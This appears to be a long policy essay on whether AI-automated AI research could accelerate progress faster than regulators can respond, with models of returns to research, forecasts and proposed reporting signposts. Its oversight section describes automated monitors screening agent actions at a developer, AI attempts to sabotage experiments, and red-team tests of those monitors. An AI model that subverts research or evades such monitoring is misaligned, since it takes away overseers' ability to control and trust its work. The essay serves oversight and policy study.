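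Some changes have no trend line. Zvi reports in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that US agencies and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption in late 2026 after recent advances in cryptography. He was still waiting for the facts to become clearer, and his account doesn't establish how much AI contributed. In *AI #196*, he reports that Claude and a mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If these second-hand reports are right, regulators would struggle to follow such abilities with a standard test, because few people would think to write the test until the ability had appeared.

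### Gemini 4 from inside and outside

Google DeepMind's recent models show that the same progress can look very different to a company and to outsiders. In August 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis dismissed Gemini and no longer counted DeepMind among the frontier developers, according to Xataka. A few months later, the four Gemini 4 models had put the company back at the front.

DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, discussed the recovery with the Financial Times in November. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he credited the recent leap to AI's help in building new models. Xataka's account puts less weight on that and more on investments the company had made six or seven months earlier, which paid off gradually. He insisted there had been no big sudden change.

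This resembles the hypothetical company whose smooth progress looked like a jump to outsiders. But it is one executive's account of his own company's success, and he gave no internal measurements to check it against. If he is right, DeepMind could have had some idea of the coming improvement about six months before the public did. That would cover two thirds of the nine-month response in the earlier examples, but only if the company had told officials what it expected.

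### Which of the four claims the record supports

The evidence best supports the claim that gains within one review cycle are bounded, at least for broad measures and yearly reviews. Extending the ECI's trend line from any point since late 2024 would have given a roughly correct forecast for a year later. The same method would have failed in early 2024, because the pace was about to double. But even a steady rise of 14 points a year would add 56 points to the index over four years, considerably more than the 40 that separate GPT-4 from GPT-6 Astra.

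The claim that progress has been gradual is much weaker for individual skills, as ARC-AGI-3 and the cyber results show. Legislators worried about one dangerous ability should therefore use a far higher p than the 0.4 percent from older technologies, though I don't think the record is good enough to give them a precise figure.

The claim that gains are visible has some support too, because regulators can see the broad trend. But they see it late, METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models, and public scores leave out unreleased models.

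Test scores are weak evidence of whether early harms will be small enough to repair. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos. Disclosure gives defenders a chance to fix the flaws, but it doesn't show that they did so before attackers used them.

A capability trend also cannot show that institutions will act within the warning time. It can only indicate how long they have, and METR's estimates leave that very uncertain. If officials took nine months to respond, they would have about ten months to spare at the slowest of METR's estimated rates of progress and would be roughly a week late at the fastest.

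## Whether automated AI research could outrun regulators

The trends above come from a period when people did most AI research. Companies are now handing much of that work to their own models, and by May 2026 AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code. If AI came to do nearly all the research, the pace of progress would depend on how good the AI already was, and past trends would be of little use for estimating how long regulators have.

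### How AI could speed up its own development

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. One trip round the loop might go like this:

1. A company sets its current model to work on research, such as writing training code, running experiments and finding out why some of them fail.
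2. The model finds a way to train or run AI with less computing power.
3. The company uses the saving to train a more capable successor, or to run more copies of the model it has.
4. The larger or abler workforce starts on the next improvement.

Automated AI researchers could far outnumber human ones. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, assuming that the AI is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than today's systems. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even 2 million is far more than the thousands of people now doing this work at frontier companies.

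Better hardware could feed back in a similar way, because AI can help design chips. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who kept doubling computing speeds and ran on the faster computers. If the first doubling took two years and each later one took half as long as the last, speed would become infinite after four years. Ord (2026) repeats the example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* but notes practical limits on how quickly anyone can produce a new generation of chips. Factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a company can deploy better software almost immediately. Researchers therefore worry most about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly the same.

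### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The loop accelerates only if the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for this. The returns to research effort, r, describe the balance. Chan and colleagues start from an equation that economists use for innovation, in which A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour:

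**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

λ measures how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, and better software supplies proportionally more research, then E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and r is λ/β.

When r is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the one before, about 23 percent longer if λ is 0.7 and β is 1. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress accelerates until r falls below 1, which must happen eventually because computation has physical limits.

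Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that progress would accelerate. But the 90 percent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly the pace could rise. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. Training efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months through better software. Starting from there, nine doublings take

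**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months**

By then the pace has risen more than tenfold, and a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks.

The calculation assumes that AI has already taken over all the research, that r doesn't fall, and that nothing else runs short. The average λ is also suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, but economists usually cap λ at 1 because, as Ord explains, people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The size of λ matters because the timetable depends on λ − β rather than on r. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same but the tenfold rise would take about 32 months. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any burst of progress when millions of AI researchers first start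 work.

The estimates of r may be too high or too low. They come from years in which companies also used far more compute, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the added compute, which would make r too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains only in large training runs. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

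### Whether compute would run short

Automated AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. If careful thought can replace some of the experiments, AI systems could keep helping to build better ones even with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, millions of automated researchers would have to wait to run experiments on the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so they could see how far the companies shifted from people to compute. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in compute per employee when the price of compute relative to wages changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for an explosion to be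 possible. If it is below 1, compute becomes a bottleneck, and an explosion could happen only if human researchers could have produced one without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The first model gives an elasticity of 2.58. The second, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The same 27 observations thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments show what will work in large models.

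The data can't settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training compute in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs 10 percent. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both elasticities could be wrong.

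More efficient software wouldn't remove this bottleneck by itself, because it would make the largest training runs and the experiments more powerful by the same proportion. AI researchers would have to get better at predicting how large models will perform from results on small ones. People can already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how much better AI could become at it.

### Data, human tasks and training time

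Models also need data, and according to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Developers have found a way around this in mathematics and programming by having models generate attempts that a computer can check. This method suits AI research because a program can often test whether a change helped. It suits biology less because many of the answers have to come from a laboratory. Automated AI research might therefore continue despite a shortage of data, but with the gains concentrated in fields where computers can check the results.

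Tasks that only people can do may be a more serious obstacle. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a company in which AI never quite takes over all the research. AI can improve in capability, the share of research tasks it can do, or in efficiency, the amount of research it does per unit of compute. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to do theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

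Having to wait for people limits how much research a company can produce. Tadepalli assumes that more work on some tasks can partly make up for less work on others. Under that assumption, AI that could do half the tasks would raise output to at most about 6 times what people produce alone, however much compute the company had. AI that could do 90 percent of the tasks would raise the limit to about 370 times. If tasks couldn't make up for one another at all, the limits would be only 2 times and 10 times.

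An explosion requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates them at 3.45 and 1.07 from recent data, with wide intervals that include values below 1 for both, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. That figure is more a measure of how uncertain the evidence is than a forecast. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress but in 85 percent of the fastest fifth, and published estimates of that rate of progress differ by a factor of ten. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so the true chance of an explosion is lower if such a shortage would stop the feedback loop.

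Finally, some steps take time no matter how many researchers a company has. A frontier training run, for example, can last three months or more. Ord calls the time needed to complete one loop the generation time, and proves that progress can't become infinite by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Such a rapid fall seems very unlikely, so he expects progress to accelerate for a period, then settle into fast but steady growth, and eventually plateau.

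Progress could still be very rapid even if the generation time stayed fixed. Suppose that each generation takes three months and that software improves twofold in the first, then fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold. After a year it would be 1,024 times as good, and the public might have seen four releases. Iterative regulation relies on society learning from the harm done by moderately powerful models, and Ord warns that bigger steps between releases would remove the chance to do so. Companies may also be able to shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, though it isn't clear how far that can go.

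### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI could keep accelerating its own progress if a company stopped adding staff and chips. They measure capability with the ECI, and their condition is

**return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1**

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. A model gains 6.5 ECI points when its effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. The condition therefore holds if a model that scores one point higher makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

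Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold, which would have required them to become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points.

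They conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but the threshold depends on uncertain estimates of growth. In one estimate they list, software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's reported gain would already exceed. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months.

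The gain per point is probably also rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues accept that the loop is still too weak but think newer systems are approaching the threshold.

### The case against an explosion

If AI were already speeding up AI research a great deal, the trend lines should be getting steeper. In September 2026 Naam argued that the rate of progress had stayed constant. The ECI gives him some support, since the top score has risen in nearly a straight line since late 2024, while the share of Anthropic's code written by AI went from low single digits to over 80 percent. Writing code may never have been what held researchers back. OpenAI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours fits Naam's claim less well, since it doubled between March and October, though a rising success rate doesn't necessarily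 mean that progress is accelerating.

This is good evidence that partial automation has done less than many people expected. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the tasks that humans still do could be slowing the rest of the work until AI can do them too.

AI may also run out of things it is good at improving. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process and then stalls. If two steps each use half the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI could accelerate in fields where results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics, without improving much at messier work.

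Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a broader argument about experiments. Intelligence helps a researcher choose which idea to test but doesn't make the test any shorter. Suppose that a share s of the available ideas would work, and that an AI picks the best one with probability q and otherwise chooses at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is

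**q + (1 − q) × s**

If good ideas are very rare, an AI with a q of 0.9 succeeds at most nine times as often as a researcher with a q of 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, the AI's advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory, even an AI that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time, up from 9.4.

The ninefold limit depends on the value of q assumed for the ordinary researcher. If q were 0.009 instead of 0.1, the limit would be a hundredfold. The point about slow tests is stronger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also expect drug development and particle physics to speed up less than mathematics, but they still predict a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

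Luuk concedes that trial and error is much faster in purely digital fields, and AI research is largely digital. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that a very intelligent AI would quickly invent dangerous physical technologies. Luuk also counts anything that takes months to years as slow, but progress at that pace would still be too fast for many of the laws described earlier to work.

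### Forecasts

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 and has since updated its timelines. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. In August 2025, METR ran a pilot survey of experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger panel in 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

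| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in its 2025 scenario | Superintelligence emerges through self-improvement | 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, from "tentative extrapolations" | AI completes AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Jack Clark | An AI system could build its own successor without help | 60 percent by the end of 2028 |
| METR's pilot survey | Effective compute grows three times as fast | 20 percent (experts) or 8 percent (superforecasters) by 2029 |
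| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster), if it happens before 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the most demanding, because a single occupation in which people still did better would delay the date. Someone could therefore accept both Clark's forecast and the panel's, but only by believing that AI could build its own successors for about twenty years without mastering every kind of office work. That would require the feedback loop to be weak or confined to a few fields. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

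The METR survey is the most relevant to regulators because it covered the pace of progress rather than the arrival of a particular kind of AI. Its respondents thought a threefold acceleration unlikely, but the 8 to 20 percent chance they gave it is well above the 4 percent at which hedging became worthwhile in the earlier invented example.

### What an annual review would catch

Suppose AI takes over all AI research the day after an annual review. The table shows how many times software quality would double before each of the next two reviews, starting from the current 4.5 months per doubling. The fading case uses the earlier values of 0.7 for λ and 1 for β, and the accelerating case uses the averages from Ho and Whitfill's estimates.

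| Outcome | Doublings in the first year | Doublings in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Progress fades (r = 0.7) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Progress stays steady (r = 1) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Progress accelerates (r about 1.4) | 3.7 | The equation reaches infinity in month 19 |
| Progress becomes ten times faster, then stays steady | 27 | 27 |

An annual review should work better than it does now if progress slows, and officials might use it to relax precautions that are no longer needed. If progress stays steady, the review works about as well as it does today, though it may still be too slow for a particular danger.

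In the accelerating case, software has improved about 13-fold by the first review, instead of the usual 6-fold, and the pace is about 2.7 times today's. Officials might well miss this, because Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 acceleration used data from more than a year and a half after it began, and in this case the pace rises tenfold within 17 months. By the second review, the equation has already broken down, predicting infinitely good software. Some real limit would have slowed progress before then, but officials would have had only one scheduled chance to act, while the evidence was still ambiguous.

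Ord shows that even better measurements of returns over a limited period could not confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how the returns change later. He still counts a return above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, so regulators who wait for proof are likely to wait too long.

The scenario in the last row of the table can happen even if r is not above 1. Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up alone would be dangerous, because it would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year. An annual review would then cover as much progress as a review held every ten years does now, and the nine-month response from the earlier examples would span seven and a half years of progress at today's pace.

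Fixed procedures could also keep institutions from responding faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example from the Covid pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration held its meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If AI progress were ten times as fast as today, a one-month delay would cover ten months of progress at the current rate.

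## Signposts of automated AI research

Suppose again that AI took over all the research at a leading company and progress accelerated until, after about 17 months, it was ten times as fast as before. For a nine-month response to finish by then, the company would have to reach the signpost by about month eight, when progress was only 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders would struggle to notice a change of that size in time. Regulators would therefore need evidence from inside the companies on whether AI is doing the research, whether that is speeding up progress, and whether people can still check the work.

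*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research. They cover what AI can do alone, what resources a company gives it, how much of the work it does, how well people oversee it and how fast progress is. The paper warns that many of these measures lag, so there may be much less time left to act once they look alarming.

### What AI can do alone

Capability tests give the earliest warning, because a model has to be able to do research before a company can hand it over to the model. In these tests, a model has to write research code, repeat published experiments or pick the most promising idea. The tests cost less than the other measures, and companies already publish many of the results.

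Benchmarks can overstate or understate AI systems' ability to do research. Their tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks, and some of the material may have leaked into the model's training data. Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models reach the top of the scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* mentions one on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top fifteen months later.

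A more informative experiment compares people, AI, and people working with AI on the same tasks. If people with AI do better than AI alone, the people are still contributing something. If that gap closed on a wide range of research tasks, a company would lose little by removing the people, and regulators would have good reason to expect it to do so. But these experiments are expensive, and the results depend on the participants' skill.

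OpenAI's claims show why regulators should ask separately about tasks that AI finishes without help. In *Research acceleration*, the company said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. OpenAI's claim may be fair, since interns need help too, but a simple count of completed tasks would credit AI with a lot of work that needed human help. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

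### Where the compute goes

A company that relies on automated researchers has to give them compute to run on. The most direct measure of this shift is the share of research compute that goes to AI-led rather than human-led work. Companies track their compute closely for budgeting, so officials could see a change within weeks if they received the figures. They would want to know about changes like OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of compute used for internal coding.

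The split can mislead when models become more efficient, because agents may then do more research with a smaller share of the chips. Companies may also classify the same job differently. Anthropic evidently keeps such records. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, safety work used about 6 percent of the company's AI research compute in one week of July 2026, and 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out. One week is a small sample, and Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned outside check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

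A simpler measure is compute's share of the research budget:

**compute share = compute costs for research / total research spending**

If a company spends 300 on staff and 700 on compute, compute's share of the total is 70 percent. The share rises to 80 percent if the company spends 1,200 on compute and the same amount on staff. This increase could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but the company may instead have paid more for its chips or started a larger training run.

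The number of researchers a company employs is an unreliable sign of how close it is to automating AI research. Until AI can do every part of the job, better tools may make each researcher more valuable. A company could therefore keep hiring as it automates more of the work, until shortly before it needs hardly any researchers.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic and Google have published several figures on how much of their work AI does. All of them come from the companies themselves.

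| Company | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) that AI wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Research and development in which Claude at least "collaborates" | Over 90% in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
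| Google DeepMind | Code that AI wrote | Over 75% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes with very little human involvement | 11.9% in September 2026 |

AI's share of the work at Google can be over 75 percent or about 12 percent, depending on the definition. Both figures come from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, as described in Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı*.

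The share of code that AI writes tends to make automation look more important than it is. One estimate, from an exchange on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer real research gains from how much code engineers produce. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding only doubles the number of finished projects. If the amount of code rises much more than that, either the other work has sped up too or much of the code is waste. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his model.

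Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads is more ambitious. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude hadn't reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

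To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic concedes that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that companies have no standard method for such measurements.

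The index probably measures a real change, but it could exaggerate how sudden the change was. In August, at least 64 percent of the work was at AL3, the level just below "leads". A modest improvement in Claude could move much of that work up at once, so the index would jump even though Claude had improved gradually. Another contributor to Redwood Research's blog objects to any "fraction of work" measure because AI also changes which work a company does. A sample from July's records may include many tasks that nobody would have bothered with before Claude made them easy.

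The index could also miss the most important change. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the research but still has to wait for people to choose its direction. Automating that last step could speed up progress enormously while raising the index by only five points.

Kavukcuoglu did not quantify how much AI's help had sped up Google DeepMind's releases, so officials can't base a regulatory trigger on his explanation. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he also did not fully describe the training process.

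### How much people check

Oversight metrics show whether people are keeping up with the AI. A company can record how long its researchers spend reviewing the AI's work, how many defects they miss, which actions the AI may take without approval, and how often the AI tries to subvert the research, for example by sabotaging an experiment.

Anthropic has published some of these figures too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screened every action in advance and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for another automated check, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. Raj also reports these figures in *AI is now building AI*. They leave out the checking that staff do as part of their ordinary work.

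A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most of what they do wrong. A rise in detected subversion attempts could likewise mean worse behaviour or better detection. One way to tell is to instruct an AI to subvert the work and see how often the monitors catch it. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that this mainly tests the automated monitors and doesn't show whether the people in charge understand the research.

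The lag may be only hours for a bug in a program, but a mistaken research finding may go unnoticed long after other work depends on it. Review time is a quicker signal. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that by mid-2026 Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the constraint at Anthropic. A company in that position can speed up by reviewing less. If its output of code doubled while its staff spent the same number of hours on review, each change would get half as much review time, and officials could see that before any defect caused trouble. They would also need the defect rate, because less review might be justified if the AI had become more reliable.

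### How fast progress is

Regulators worry most about faster progress, but it is the last sign of automated AI research to appear. One measure of progress is the compute needed to reach a fixed test score. If a company needs half as much as it did a year ago, its efficiency has doubled. This measure does not show how capable the company's best model is.

The measure also doesn't show why progress speeds up. When the top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in April 2024, AI was doing little of the research. A warning system for automated research that tracked only speed would have given a false alarm.

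Asking staff is quicker but unreliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both figures could be roughly true, since people can work much faster on their own tasks but still have to wait for experiments. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

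### The twofold alarm

One proposed warning sign is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress, caused by AI itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold, defined as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

In April 2026 Anthropic thought it was far from the point at which AI would double overall progress. Its staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company estimated that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and puts the necessary gain at about fivefold, if each researcher really worked that much faster. On that view, Anthropic was either almost at the threshold or wrong about the fourfold gain.

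METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) also found that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Much of the evidence was not public, so outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's case.

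METR's November assessment largely supersedes Anthropic's reassurance. After spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

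Whether this crosses the threshold depends on details that nobody can measure precisely. A doubling adds 100 percent to the old pace, so if AI caused 80 percent of that increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast, just short of two. Applying the same 80 percent to METR's whole range gives 1.2 to 2.6. The comparison period also matters. Anthropic's definition refers to progress from 2018 to 2024, and METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say by how much. He promised a separate company analysis, including where Anthropic stands against its policy.

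The alarm may also come too late. In the accelerating example, progress becomes twice as fast about nine and a half months after AI takes over the research and ten times as fast about seven and a half months after that. A nine-month response that began at the doubling would finish about six weeks after the tenfold speedup, even if officials saw the doubling immediately. If they first waited three months to confirm that the doubling would last, they would have only four and a half months left to respond. An alarm set at 1.5 times the original speed would leave almost 11 months.

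The actual situation may be less worrying than the example, because Anthropic's researchers still use Claude mainly as an assistant, so the doubling seems to have arrived well before full automation. But METR dated the acceleration to October 2025 and published its findings thirteen months later. Anthropic's own report on Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest internal models, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Zvi argues that progress could still look steady from released models alone, apart from one step up at Claude Mythos. The steady line in Epoch's public index therefore supports Naam less than it seemed to.

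Regulators should therefore start looking for signs of automated AI research well before the pace of AI progress has doubled. By the time they can confirm a doubling, they should be deciding what to restrict.

### False alarms

Earlier alarms would be wrong more often. Suppose that there is a 5 percent chance in any quarter that an AI-driven acceleration begins. A signpost detects 80 percent of real cases, but it also goes off in 10 percent of the quarters when nothing has begun. In 1,000 quarters there would be 50 real cases, and the signpost would catch 40 of them. It would also give 95 false alarms in the other 950 quarters. The chance that any one alarm is right is

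**40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent**

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be useful. When it goes off, the probability of a real acceleration rises from 5 percent to 30, which is ample reason to send inspectors and ask for more data. Officials would make about two unnecessary inspections over five years. Halting a company's research on the same evidence would be much harder to defend. If the alarm has a 30 percent chance of being right, an action is worthwhile only if its benefit when the alarm is right is more than about 2.3 times the harm it does when the alarm is wrong.

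Officials can do better by combining signposts. The table assumes that each signpost has the same error rates as before and that the signposts' errors are independent.

| Rule for acting | Real cases caught | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One signpost goes off | 80% | 30% |
| Both of two go off | 64% | 77% |
| Any two of three go off | 90% | 63% |
| All three go off | 51% | 96% |

Requiring two of the three signposts before raising an alarm catches more real cases than relying on a single signpost, and makes an alarm twice as likely to be right. Requiring all three makes an alarm most likely to be right but misses almost half of the real cases. A sensible plan would be to inspect when one signpost is triggered, and to consider temporary limits on internal use or further training when two are.

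It is hard to find independent signposts when all the numbers come from one company. Suppose that whenever one of two signposts gives a false alarm, the other does so half the time. If both go off, the chance that they are right is about 40 percent, compared with 77 percent if their false alarms were independent. Officials should choose measures with different sources and different weaknesses. An outside test of research ability, a company's compute records and a count of AI-led work would be a better set than three surveys of the same staff.

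Someone also has to decide in advance what action each alarm will require. Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of progress, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no proposed level at which the company's published measures of automation and oversight would trigger limits. The 26 percent figure could therefore double without any rule requiring a response.

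### What companies should report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. The idea has some support inside the industry, since two of the co-authors are Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The reports would help officials judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, whether one has begun and whether people still have control. To judge how likely one is, officials would need to know how each company divides its research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers, because current estimates of r are weak without those figures.

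*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends starting with confidential reports to governments on compute use, compute's share of spending, AI's part in high-stakes decisions and attempts at subversion. The paper doesn't set a timetable, so the one below is a suggestion based on the nine-month response, which allows two months for detection. With quarterly reports, those two months could pass before anyone read the relevant report.

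| What to report | To whom | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by AI researchers, and compute's share of research spending | Government, in confidence | Monthly |
| Pace of progress, including unreleased models | Government and an outside evaluator with access to the data | Monthly, and at once if it crosses a trigger |
| Results of research tests, with and without human help | Government testers, with a public summary | Before a new model starts research inside the company |
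| Share of research that AI leads, on a common scale | Government and auditors, with a public total | Quarterly |
| AI's part in decisions such as starting a large training run | Government, in confidence | After each decision |
| Human review time and defects | Auditors | Quarterly |
| Serious attempts by AI to subvert research | Government | Within days |

Companies' main objection to disclosure is the need for secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published assessment. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a good reason not to publish the details, but a much weaker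 reason not to show them to a few officials in a secure room. Because officials could leak them, they should collect no more detail than they need. Publishing only industry totals would give companies limited protection, because in a group of two or three, each could subtract its own figure and learn a lot about the others.

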